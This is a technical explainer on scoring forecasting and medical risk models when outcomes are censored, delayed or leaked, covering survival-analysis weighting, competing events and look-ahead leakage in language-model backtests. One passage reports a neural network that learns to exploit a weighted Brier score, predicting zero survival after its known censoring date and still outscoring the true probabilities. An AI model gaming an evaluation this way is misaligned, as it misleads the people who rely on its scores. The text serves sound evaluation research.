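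The best model's AUC was 0.77 for cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening round, three years later, and 0.69 for cancers found at or after that round. Rothwell and colleagues suggest that the models may be detecting subtle signs of cancers that were already present. A five-year AUC therefore reflects both how well a model finds cancers that radiologists missed and how well it predicts cancers that haven't yet formed.

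*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a concordance index of only 0.63 for Mexican women. For those scanned on one manufacturer's machines it was 0.55, although the margin of error ran from 0.4 to 0.7. An earlier test by Mirai's developers had suggested that the model would work almost anywhere. They used 128,793 stored mammograms from seven hospitals in five countries, 3,815 of which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within five years. The index was between 0.75 and 0.84, and was no lower abroad than at the Boston hospital where they had trained the model.

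Sybil has also had several tests on stored scans. Behrman (2025), in *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk*, reports one at UI Health, the hospital system of the University of Illinois Chicago. The researchers used 2,092 first screening scans from 2014 to 2024. In this group, 62% of the participants were non-Hispanic Black, whereas previous American tests had used groups that were more than 90% white. The AUC fell steadily with the horizon:

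| Years after the scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Of the patients, 68 developed lung cancer, fewer than the minimum of 100 events that Collins and colleagues recommend. Follow-up ranged from zero to 10.2 years. A patient scanned in 2023 could contribute to the one-year result but not yet to the six-year result, so the later figures depend mainly on older scans. The team plans to run prospective trials.

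The choice of patients can affect the result as much as the study design. UI Health's patients were attending routine screening, and many probably had nothing suspicious in their lungs, which would have made them easy to rank below the patients with early tumours. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, where everyone had a nodule, Sybil's concordance index over six years was 0.641. Some of these patients had scans with contrast dye, which Sybil's developers had not used, but excluding those patients raised the one-year AUC by only 0.012.

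A stored cohort can also test forecasts over ten years. Mikael Eriksson of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and his colleagues built a model that estimates a woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer from her mammogram and age. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk* reports a test on 8,696 women from two case-cohort studies, one Swedish and one from Olmsted County in Minnesota. The model's average ten-year risks were 3.14% in Sweden and 3.83% in Minnesota, both within about 1% of the observed rates. In the sample itself, 1,633 women (19%) developed cancer, so without weights for the women who stayed healthy, the model would have appeared to underestimate the risk several times over. The AUC for invasive cancer was 0.72 in both countries. The Minnesota result is stronger evidence because the developers had trained the model on other women from the same Swedish cohort.

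*A long-term image-derived AI risk model for primary prevention of breast cancer* (Eriksson, 2024) is a retrospective test, although its statement that the ten-year risks "were calculated at study entry" could suggest a prospective one. The women joined between 2009 and 2017, years before the model existed. When the model was applied to the mammograms from when they joined, most of the outcomes were already known.

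Eriksson's model did better than Mirai, whose AUC was 0.64 in Minnesota. But Mirai forecasts up to five years ahead, so a ten-year test puts it at a disadvantage. A third group, from Atlanta, had a shorter follow-up. According to DenseBreast-info's *New Paper*, it consisted of 269 women with cancer and 1,345 matched controls. Matching makes this group less useful for checking the probabilities from Eriksson's model, but the model's AUC of about 0.70 is still some evidence that it can rank patients elsewhere.

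Stored mammograms from the 2010s, such as those from NHS screening in 2014, have the advantage that the women had no AI risk scores to act on. New mammograms are losing this advantage. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* reports that American guidelines for 2026 advise women with an elevated five-year score from an AI model to consider an MRI scan as well as annual mammograms. Some women in a cohort that starts now will therefore have extra scans because of their scores.

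### Splitting records by date or at random

If no separate cohort is available, developers have to divide the records they already hold. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) did this in more than one way in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their model, Delphi-2M, works like a small language model that processes a person's past diagnoses instead of words. It predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases the person will get next, and when. They trained it on records from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010.

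For the random split, they trained the model on 402,799 people and tested it on another 100,639. The average AUC across diseases was 0.76. Some of these predictions were easy, because doctors often record several related diagnoses within a few weeks. When the model could use only records at least ten years older than the diagnosis, the average fell to 0.70. The researchers also used the test group to choose the model's settings, so that group's outcomes influenced the model somewhat.

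For the date split, the researchers gave the model all records through June 2020, ignored the following year, and scored it on diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022, where its average AUC was 0.69. Much of the difference from 0.76 may come from the one-year gap, which removed the easy predictions. Many of the 471,057 people in this test were also in the training data, but the scored diagnoses came after the training records ended.

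The researchers then applied the unchanged model to the health registers of 1.93 million people in Denmark. The model used records up to the start of 2016 to predict diagnoses in 2017, with an average AUC of 0.67. This is a good result for a model that wasn't trained on Danish data, especially as the registers contained no information about smoking, alcohol or weight. The test was retrospective, since the 2017 diagnoses were already old when the model was built. Like the British date split, it counted only one year of diagnoses, so it can't measure how well the model predicts disease ten or twenty years ahead.

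The evidence for those longer forecasts comes from the random split. Delphi-2M received people's records up to age 60 and simulated the rest of their medical histories. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct. After twenty years, fewer than 14% were, compared with 12–13% for predictions that used only age and sex, so a person's medical history added very little by then.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that come from how UK Biobank collects its data. Some participants' files lack hospital records, so these people can fall just as ill as others without the diagnosis reaching the database. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record. Some of those people were certainly sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that part of the difference is an artefact of incomplete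 data.

A random split can't reveal this kind of error because the same gaps occur in the training and test records, so the model scores well by predicting which diagnoses the database will contain. Splitting by date doesn't help either if the gaps persist. The Danish registers are a better check because Denmark collects its records differently, though the small fall in AUC doesn't show how much of the model's accuracy came from the gaps.

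Random splits are especially weak when the data set is small. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a prognostic model for predicting post-discharge mortality risk*, studied 664 heart attack patients from one Chinese hospital, randomly choosing 464 for training and 200 for testing. Only eight people in the test group (4%) died. The abstract reports a 12-month AUC of 0.864 for the test group, with a margin of error from 0.604 to 0.965. The results section reports 0.785 for the same group and gives 0.864 as the AUC for the training patients. Eight deaths are too few to distinguish these two values with much confidence.

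A date split would have been a more realistic test of the heart attack model, but it would have left too little follow-up. The hospital treated the patients between January 2020 and July 2022, and the researchers stopped following them on 31 January 2023. If they had trained the model on patients from 2020 and 2021 and tested it on those from 2022, the test patients would have had six to thirteen months of follow-up, too little to check a 24-month prediction. Testing on earlier patients would provide longer follow-up but leave fewer patients for training. The alternative is to keep the recent patients and use statistical methods that account for incomplete follow-up.

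## Scoring when many outcomes are still missing

Suppose a language model gave each of 1,000 claims about technology a 20% chance of coming true within five years. It made 500 of these forecasts five years ago and 500 two years ago, and in both groups exactly 20% of the claims come true within five years. Of the older claims, 100 came true (40 of them in the first two years) and 400 did not. Of the newer claims, 40 have come true so far and 460 are undecided.

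Statisticians call the undecided cases censored, meaning that observation ended before it was known whether the event would happen within the horizon. Here, cases are censored only because not enough time has passed. In a medical cohort, a patient may also have moved abroad or stopped answering letters.

The easiest way to score the model is to leave out the undecided claims. That leaves 140 successes among 540 settled claims, or 26%, so the model seems to have underestimated. But a claim can come true at any time, whereas it can fail only when its five years are up. The newer group has therefore supplied 40 successes and no failures. (For the same reason, a forecaster who learns that a two-year-old claim is already settled can infer that it came true.)

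Evaluators could instead count the 460 undecided claims as failures. The rate is then 140/1,000, or 14%, which is too low because about 60 of those claims will come true over the next three years.

Both shortcuts can also make evaluators prefer the wrong model. A forecast of 20% costs 0.64 if the claim comes true and 0.04 if it fails. On the settled claims alone, the model's Brier score is

(140 × 0.64 + 400 × 0.04) / 540 = 0.196

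and a rival that gave every claim 26% would beat it with 0.192. If undecided claims count as failures, the model scores 0.124 and a rival that gave every claim 14% would beat it with 0.120. Once all 1,000 claims are settled, the correct forecast will score 0.160 and both rivals 0.164.

### Kaplan–Meier and censoring weights

In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses each case for as long as anyone observed it. In the example, all 1,000 claims were under observation for the first two years. During that time 80 came true, which left 920. After that, only the older group provides information. It had 460 open claims at year two, and 400 of them had still not come true at year five. The estimated chance that a claim gets through all five years without coming true is

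920/1,000 × 400/460 = 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80

so the estimated success rate is 20%. In general, evaluators go through the times at which events happened. If *n* cases are under observation just before one of these times and *d* of them then have the event, they multiply the running total by 1 − *d*/*n*.

This gives an overall rate, but a Brier score needs an outcome to compare with each forecast. The usual solution is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, in which the cases that evaluators could follow stand in for those they could not. At year two, 920 claims were open, and evaluators could follow half of them further. Each claim settled after that point therefore counts twice. The 80 earlier successes have a weight of 1, the 60 later successes and 400 failures have a weight of 2, and the undecided claims have a weight of 0. The weighted success rate is (80 + 2 × 60)/1,000, or 20%, and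 the weighted Brier score is

(200 × 0.64 + 800 × 0.04) / 1,000 = 0.160

The general formula is

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast and *y*ᵢ the outcome. Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that a case is still under observation *t* years after time zero. The weight *w*ᵢ is 1/*G*(time of the event) for a case that had the event, 1/*G*(horizon) for a case followed to the end without one, and 0 for an undecided case. Evaluators usually estimate *G* with the Kaplan–Meier method, treating the end of observation as the event. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains why long survivors get the largest weights: the longer a patient lives, the more likely it is that observation ends first.

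Weighting removes the bias, but it can't replace the missing information. If the claims are independent, the Kaplan–Meier estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 complete claims and 1.8 for the 500 older ones alone. The 500 newer claims therefore add only about as much information as 100 complete ones. Related claims would make all these standard errors larger. Weights can also become very large. If evaluators could follow only one case in 100 to the end, each of those cases would count 100 times, and a few surprising outcomes could determine the score.

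A simpler method is to score only cases whose full horizon has passed. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, recommend this when evaluators know in advance when observation of each case will end. In the example, evaluators would score only the 500 older claims and leave out the newer group's 40 successes.

| Method | Estimated success rate | Brier score of the 20% forecast |
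|---|---|---|
| Settled claims only | 26% | 0.196 |
| Undecided claims counted as failures | 14% | 0.124 |
| Kaplan–Meier rate and weighted score | 20% | 0.160 |
| Only claims made five years ago | 20% | 0.160 |

Kvamme and Borgan's method doesn't work for patients who drop out, because nobody knows when a patient who has already developed cancer would otherwise have moved away.

### The shortcuts in medical models

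Developers who use these shortcuts in training build the same errors into their models. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 ways of predicting cardiovascular disease, using the records of 3.6 million patients in England. Models that treated censored patients as free of the disease substantially underestimated risk. This did not show up in the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients and was about 0.87 for all the models. A neural network gave risks of between 2.4% and 7.2% to patients whose risk was about 10% according to QRISK3, which allows for censoring. Some of that gap may have other causes, because the methods also disagreed widely with one another.

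In *Literature‐informed ensemble machine learning for three‐year diabetic kidney disease risk prediction*, Tourkmani, Al‐Harbi and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes will develop kidney disease, or whether existing disease will progress, within three years. Of the 18,742 patients, most of them from a military hospital in Riyadh, 1,895 (10.1%) had no event and less than 36 months of follow-up, so their three-year outcomes were unknown. The researchers took the shortcut of excluding these patients from the models that treated the outcome as yes or no, but kept them in a survival model, which can use incomplete follow-up. The final model combines the two kinds, with 64% of the weight on the yes-or-no component.

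The researchers argue that excluding 10.1% of patients loses little information, and the effect on the overall event rate is indeed limited. If 10% of the 16,847 remaining patients had the event and none of the excluded patients ever did, the rate among all 18,742 would still be 9.0%.

But the effect could be much larger in the test group, for which the paper gives two conflicting sets of dates. According to the methods section, the test patients entered between July and December 2021, so all of them could have had three years of follow-up by the end of the study in December 2024. That conflicts with the researchers' explanation for the 1,895 incomplete records, which is that the study ended before those patients reached three years. According to the results section, the test patients entered between July and December 2024. None of them could then have had more than six months of follow-up,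 and almost all those with a known three-year outcome would be patients who had already developed kidney disease. No weighting could make up for that, so the test results are credible only if the first set of dates is right.

### When the undecided cases are different

Kaplan–Meier and the usual weights assume that the undecided cases will turn out like the ones that evaluators could follow. Suppose the newer claims are harder, so that only 10% of them will come true within five years, and 20 have done so by year two. The true rate for all 1,000 claims is then 15%. Kaplan–Meier gives

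1 − (940/1,000 × 400/460) = 18.3%

because it applies the older claims' later success rate to the newer ones. Here evaluators could notice that 8% of the older claims came true in their first two years, compared with 4% of the newer ones. If the newer claims had matched the older ones for two years and only then fallen behind, nothing in the data so far would show it.

Medical cohorts have the same problem when patients leave for reasons related to their illness. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) gives the example of cancer patients with advanced tumours, who relapse and drop out sooner. If the records don't include tumour grade, the patients who stay will seem representative of those who left, even though they are healthier.

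Lillelund and colleagues propose a score that estimates when each missing event will happen by assuming a particular statistical link between dropping out and having the event. In tests on 12 data sets in which they knew the true event times, its error was 12–16% smaller on average than that of the usual weighted score. The improvement is modest, and evaluators have to choose the form and strength of the link, because nobody observes both the dropout time and the event time for the same patient. They can reasonably try several strengths and see whether the conclusion changes.

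A new model version causes a different problem. Suppose the older forecasts of 20% came from version 1, and version 2 gave every newer claim 90%. Version 2's 460 undecided claims have a weight of zero, so evaluators score only its 40 successes, each with a Brier score of 0.01. The weighted Brier score for both versions together falls from 0.160 to 0.135, which makes version 2 look like an improvement. When all the claims are settled, the combined score will be 0.405.

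Calculating the weights separately for each version doesn't help. Nobody has followed any of version 2's claims for more than two years, so no claims with longer follow-up can represent its undecided ones, and the estimated success rate returns to 26%. Evaluators have to score each version on its own, and only over horizons its forecasts have reached. If both versions also gave two-year probabilities at time zero, evaluators can score those now for all 1,000 claims.

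Kvamme and Borgan show that a neural network can learn to exploit this weakness. They trained one on 10,000 simulated people, dropping those whose observation had ended and including a variable that indicated when it would end. The network's survival estimates followed the true probabilities up to that date and then fell to zero, yet they scored better than the true probabilities on the weighted Brier score. A model that forecasts technology could get the same information from the date of a claim.

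Kvamme and Borgan also found signs of the problem in real data from KKBox, a music streaming service, where the task was to predict when customers would cancel. At long horizons, a network trained without the censored customers did better on the usual weighted score than one that allowed for censoring. The order reversed when they scored only customers whose full horizon had passed.

### Deaths that rule out the predicted event

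A patient who dies of a heart attack will never develop lung cancer, so statisticians studying lung cancer call the death a competing event. Technology forecasts have competing events too. If one company is predicted to be the first to sell a product, a rival's earlier launch makes the forecast false.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people die of heart disease in the second year after a scan, and 60 of the 600 survivors develop lung cancer in the fifth year. The six-year risk of lung cancer is 60/1,000, or 6%. If evaluators treat the deaths as censoring, they assume that the people who died would have developed cancer at the same rate as the survivors, and Kaplan–Meier gives 60/600, or 10%. That would be the risk if nobody died of anything else.

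To estimate the actual risk, evaluators use the cumulative incidence. At each time when cancers occur, they multiply the share of people who are still alive and free of cancer, *S*, by the fraction of them who develop it, and add up the results:

cumulative incidence = Σ *S* × *d*/*n* = 0.6 × 60/600 = 6%

In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which international guidelines recommend, on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, 2,764 patients had kidney failure and 3,357 died without it. The equation's five-year predictions looked excellent against Kaplan–Meier estimates, but they were almost 10 percentage points too high on average once the researchers accounted for deaths. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the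 average prediction was 81%, but only 58% had kidney failure. A simple warning sign was that the Kaplan–Meier estimates for kidney failure, death and neither added up to 120%.

The equation's developers had treated deaths as censoring, so an evaluation with the same flaw made its wrong predictions look correct. The bias grows with the prediction horizon and was small for the two-year predictions. Censoring deaths is common. Sweeting, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *The use of repeated blood pressure measures for cardiovascular risk prediction*, also censored people who died of other causes, although their predictions covered ten years. The model from Riyadh mixes two kinds of risk, because its yes-or-no component counts deaths as non-events and its survival component censors them.

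Under the scan model's protocol, a person who dies of something else within six years should count as not having developed lung cancer, because the model predicts whether a pathologist will actually diagnose it.

### Ranking and calibration at a fixed horizon

An ordinary AUC compares people who had the event with people who did not, but who belongs in which group depends on when evaluators look. As Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, point out, someone who is free of disease early in a study may develop it later. A time-dependent AUC fixes the horizon. In the version that *Survival prediction models* uses, the cases are people who had the event by time *t*, and the controls are those still free of it at *t*:

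AUC(*t*) = P(case's forecast > control's forecast)

A person whose observation ended before *t* without an event belongs to neither group, so the remaining cases need weights.

Suppose a five-year AUC has the same pattern of follow-up as the technology claims. One case had the event in year one and a forecast of 0.6, and another had it in year four and a forecast of 0.3. Two controls had forecasts of 0.4 and 0.2. The model ranks three of the four case-control pairs correctly, so the unweighted AUC is 0.75. But the later case also represents one that evaluators couldn't follow, so its two pairs count double. The weighted AUC is (2 + 2 × 1)/(2 + 2 × 2), or 0.67. The unweighted figure is higher because early events are overrepresented and the model ranked the early one better. Models are likely to rank early events better in cancer screening, where some early "predictions" are really detections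 of tumours already present.

Researchers often also report a concordance index, which is not interchangeable with the AUC at a fixed horizon. The breast cancer recurrence model that Riley and colleagues evaluated had a concordance index of 0.67 and a five-year AUC of 0.71. *EASIX for Long-Term Prognostication in Hospitalized Heart Failure with Preserved Ejection Fraction* reports weighted AUCs at one, three and five years and uses the ordinary AUC only as a supplement, because the ordinary AUC ignores censoring and differences in follow-up.

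For calibration, Riley and colleagues again prefer a smooth curve to ten groups, even when each group's observed rate is a Kaplan–Meier estimate. To draw the curve, evaluators can give every case a pseudo-value, which measures how much that case contributes to the Kaplan–Meier estimate. With *n* cases, the pseudo-value is *n* times the estimate from all cases, minus *n* − 1 times the estimate without that case. In the technology example, each undecided claim gets 0.13, the share of claims open at year two that later came true (60/460). Evaluators can then plot these values against the forecasts as though they were outcomes.

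### Events that happened but are not on record

A laboratory may certify a solar panel months before it publishes the certificate, and a hospital may be slow to send a diagnosis to the cancer registry. If evaluators collect the data too soon, they will count some events as failures. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, use a formula for purchases that follow an online advertisement after a delay, and it applies equally to delays in reporting:

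recorded rate = true rate × share of events recorded so far

If 8% of claims have been recorded as successes and 80% of successes have been recorded so far, the true success rate is 10%. If only half of successes have been recorded, it is 16%. An evaluator can't tell which rate is right from the 8% alone.

Evaluators can use old cases with complete records to estimate what share of outcomes is still missing. Delays measured only from the reports arriving now can be misleading when the number of events is changing. For example, if half of all reports take one month and half take two, and twice as many events happened last month as the month before, two-thirds of the reports arriving now will have taken one month. Reporting will then look faster than it is. Where possible, evaluators can avoid the problem by waiting some months after the horizon before collecting outcomes.

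An event may also go unrecorded because nobody looked for it. This is called verification bias when a model's output determines who gets the definitive test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have cancer. A model flags 200 people, including 60 of those with cancer, and only the flagged people have a biopsy. The records then show only the 60 cancers that the model flagged, so it appears to have caught 100% of cancers when it actually caught 60%.

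Testing a random tenth of the 800 unflagged people would correct this. Evaluators would expect to find four cancers among those 80. Since each person tested represents ten, they would estimate that the model missed 40. But chance could easily produce two cancers or six, which would change the model's estimated detection rate to 75% or 50%.

Doctors can't ethically take biopsies from people with no sign of disease, so cancer studies usually follow everyone for years instead. That reduces the bias but doesn't remove it if flagged patients still get more scans. The solution is easier in the technology protocol, because the engineers can search equally hard for certificates for all 1,000 claims, whatever probabilities the model gave.

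### Delayed feedback in machine learning

Online advertisers have the same problem on a shorter timescale. A person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later, but the advertiser wants to update its model before then. Machine-learning researchers call this delayed feedback, and much of their work on it goes back to Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). Chapelle combined a model of whether a user will buy with one of how long buyers take. A user who still hasn't bought anything long after the predicted delay counts as a non-buyer, while one who clicked an hour ago provides little evidence either way.

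The reasoning applies to any open forecast. If *p* is the probability that the event happens within the horizon, and *F* is the share of such events that have normally happened by now, the probability that an open case will still have the event is

*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*)

For the newer technology claims, *p* is 0.2 and *F* is 0.4, because 40 of the 100 successes in the older group came within two years. The formula gives 0.12/0.92, or 13%, the same as the pseudo-value.

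Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, train one model on recent clicks to predict who will buy and a separate model on newly arrived purchases to predict delays. In a live test on the company's advertising system, this raised revenue by 1.9% and purchases and other desired actions by 2.1%. They acknowledge that the method is exact only if the pattern of delays stays the same over the whole horizon. An advertiser can check that within weeks, but for a six-year cancer forecast, the only complete evidence about delays comes from people scanned at least six years ago.

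The absence of an outcome also provides only limited information. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses how much information a learner gets when labels arrive late. If yes and no are equally likely and a tenth of the labels have arrived, knowing that the others are still missing can raise the total information to at most what about a quarter of the labels would provide.

### What monitoring can show in the meantime

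While outcomes are missing, a model's operators can still monitor its inputs and outputs. A hospital might notice that its patients are getting older, that a new scanner produces different images, or that the average predicted risk has risen. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, using artificial changes and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels. The monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs but missed every change that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud.

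Monitoring inputs alone could not have detected those changes. If a new drug halved the risk of lung cancer after the scan, the scans might look the same as before, but Sybil's predictions would be about twice as high as they should be. Monitoring inputs can also raise false alarms, since a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse.

Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. A model that gives every case 20% should have a Brier score of 0.16 if it is well calibrated, so the tool reports 0.16. If the true rate rises to 50%, the actual score becomes 0.34, but the tool keeps reporting 0.16 until someone compares the forecasts with real outcomes.

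## Finding and removing knowledge of the outcome

In a stored cohort or a backtest, knowledge of the outcomes can reach the model through the records, the choice of questions, the web pages a search returns, or the text a language model was trained on.

### Records written after time zero

Suppose evaluators run a cancer model on scans from 2015 and the patients' hospital records, which include smoking history. Nurses update that field whenever they see a patient, so someone who fell ill in 2018 may have a much fuller history than someone who stayed healthy and never came back. The model could pick out the future cancer patients by how complete the field is. To prevent this, evaluators need each record as it stood on the day of the scan, which they can't get from a database that overwrites old entries.

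Repeated measurements can also reveal the outcome. Sweeting and colleagues compared ways of using repeated blood pressure readings to predict heart disease, with data from the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities (ARIC) study, whose participants attended several examinations years apart. Averaging the readings reduces noise, but a forecast dated to the second examination can use only the first two. A reading from the fourth may reflect drugs prescribed after a heart attack, and it shows that the person lived long enough to attend.

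Financial and economic figures change after publication too. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that many databases don't give the original values. A backtest of forecasts from before the revision would use those databases to give the model corrected earnings that investors didn't have at the time. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, avoid this problem when forecasting American economic growth by using an archive that keeps every published version of each statistic. A forecast dated March 2015 therefore uses the figures available then.

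A treatment can reveal a diagnosis before anyone records it. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders blood cultures and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large American maker of hospital record systems. The model's AUC was 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had started testing or treating for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. The model seems to have relied on the doctors' suspicion. A warning is useful only before doctors suspect sepsis, so the prediction has to be made before their first order for tests or treatment, even though every entry in the record may be correctly dated.

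Developers can also cause leakage when they divide their data. If a patient has five scans and a random split puts three in the training set and two in the test set, the model can recognise the patient's anatomy and repeat the diagnosis it learned. Assigning all of a patient's scans to the same set prevents this.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator reuses the question in 2025. A model that can tell the test is taking place in 2025 could answer correctly without any information about her death. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can score the question in 2025 only because the answer is no.

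*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which gives this example, looked for similar questions in published data sets. In one set, of questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% could have been settled that early with only one answer. For example, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could have been settled by then only if the answer was yes. In another set, the share was at least 10%. A model that spotted all of that 10% and answered with certainty would have a Brier score of zero on those questions, so if it scored 0.20 on the other 90%, its overall score would be 0.18.

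The remedy is to keep a question only if evaluators could have confirmed its answer by now, whichever answer was correct. Kvamme and Borgan's rule for censored cases has the same effect, because it allows scoring only those whose full horizon has passed.

Evaluators who run short of old questions sometimes write new ones from old news reports, but journalists mostly write about things that happened. One question produced this way asks whether a body will be found in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. *Pitfalls* estimates that over 90% of the questions in that data set are too specific in this way, but acknowledges that the judgement is subjective. The wording of such questions can also let a simple classifier guess the answers. This method also leaves out some reasonable questions. If a company closes in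 early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so the test is unlikely to include a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and the correct answer was zero.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, evaluators usually rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. The language model gpt-oss-120b then rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page gave the answer). On 134 pages that people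 also rated, its ratings matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same rating.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed after publication. A search about North Korean missile launches, limited to dates before November 2021, returned a database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing later, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some dates were wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission could also reveal the outcome. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024,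 a search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaks affected forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. With only the clean pages, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than answering 50% every time (0.25). With only the pages that contained major leaks, it scored 0.108 (given as 0.10 in the abstract). Leaks would probably improve scores less in a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions with known leaks and showed the model about five leaky pages at a time, without the dozens of clean ones that the same searches returned.

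Removing the leaky pages afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an article originally predicted the wrong winner of an election and its publisher later added the result. Filtering out the article also removes a misleading prediction that a forecaster at the time would have read. The ranking of the remaining pages can also hint at the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently features the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the covid-19 pandemic.

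A safer method is to search only pages saved before time zero. The forecasting company FutureSearch built a benchmark this way, but it ranked the saved pages using live Google results, which can contain clues about the outcome. Ranking the pages by simple word matching or with an old search model would remove those clues but make the searches worse.

### Outcomes in the training text

A language model without a search tool may still have been trained on reports of the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when the training text is supposed to end, as a guide for users, not a guarantee for evaluators. OpenAI lists October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that there was no record of a meeting. When the prompt also said that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date,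 15 November. *Pitfalls* acknowledges that this may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

A model's training text on a subject can also end well before the model's stated cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of an open model, OLMo-2, for documents from the committee that sets American interest rates, and the latest was from 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. But a company can add later facts through the standing instructions it gives a model. The safest test therefore uses only outcomes from after the model's release date, provided nobody changes the model or its instructions afterwards. A less strict alternative is to use outcomes from at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

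Many researchers instead tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a way to check whether this works. Eliseev and Seleznev gave models the American interest rate, growth and inflation figures for May 2005, told them to use no other information from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same figures but dated it February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did. For a few models, the 2030 date may have changed the forecasts for other reasons, but the result gives no support for relying on the instruction.

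Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test a model's memory by asking it whether a named company's share price went up or down on a given date, or whether the answer is "unknown". Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999, although the question did not mention the loan. For companies in general, the probability of an answer other than "unknown" fell almost to zero for dates after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

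The researchers then had the model forecast share prices from news headlines. Before the cutoff, its forecasts were more accurate for the companies and dates where it was most likely to answer from memory. A one-standard-deviation increase in that likelihood strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third. The effect disappeared in 2024, after the cutoff.

A model can answer such a question correctly without remembering the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether American economic growth had exceeded 2%. Models whose training text ended too early to cover most of the answers still reached AUCs of up to 0.64. Growth was strong in some periods and weak in others, and a model's general associations with dates can happen to match that pattern. The right comparison for a suspect model's AUC is therefore the AUC of a model that can't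 have seen the answers, not the 0.5 that guessing would give.

### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can't distinguish memory of the outcomes from up-to-date knowledge, either of which could explain better scores on the earlier questions.

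One study scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training text. For each model, it divided the questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the model's Brier score with the human crowd's in each. Four of the five models did significantly better relative to the crowd on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, so they would have appeared contaminated by the usual check.

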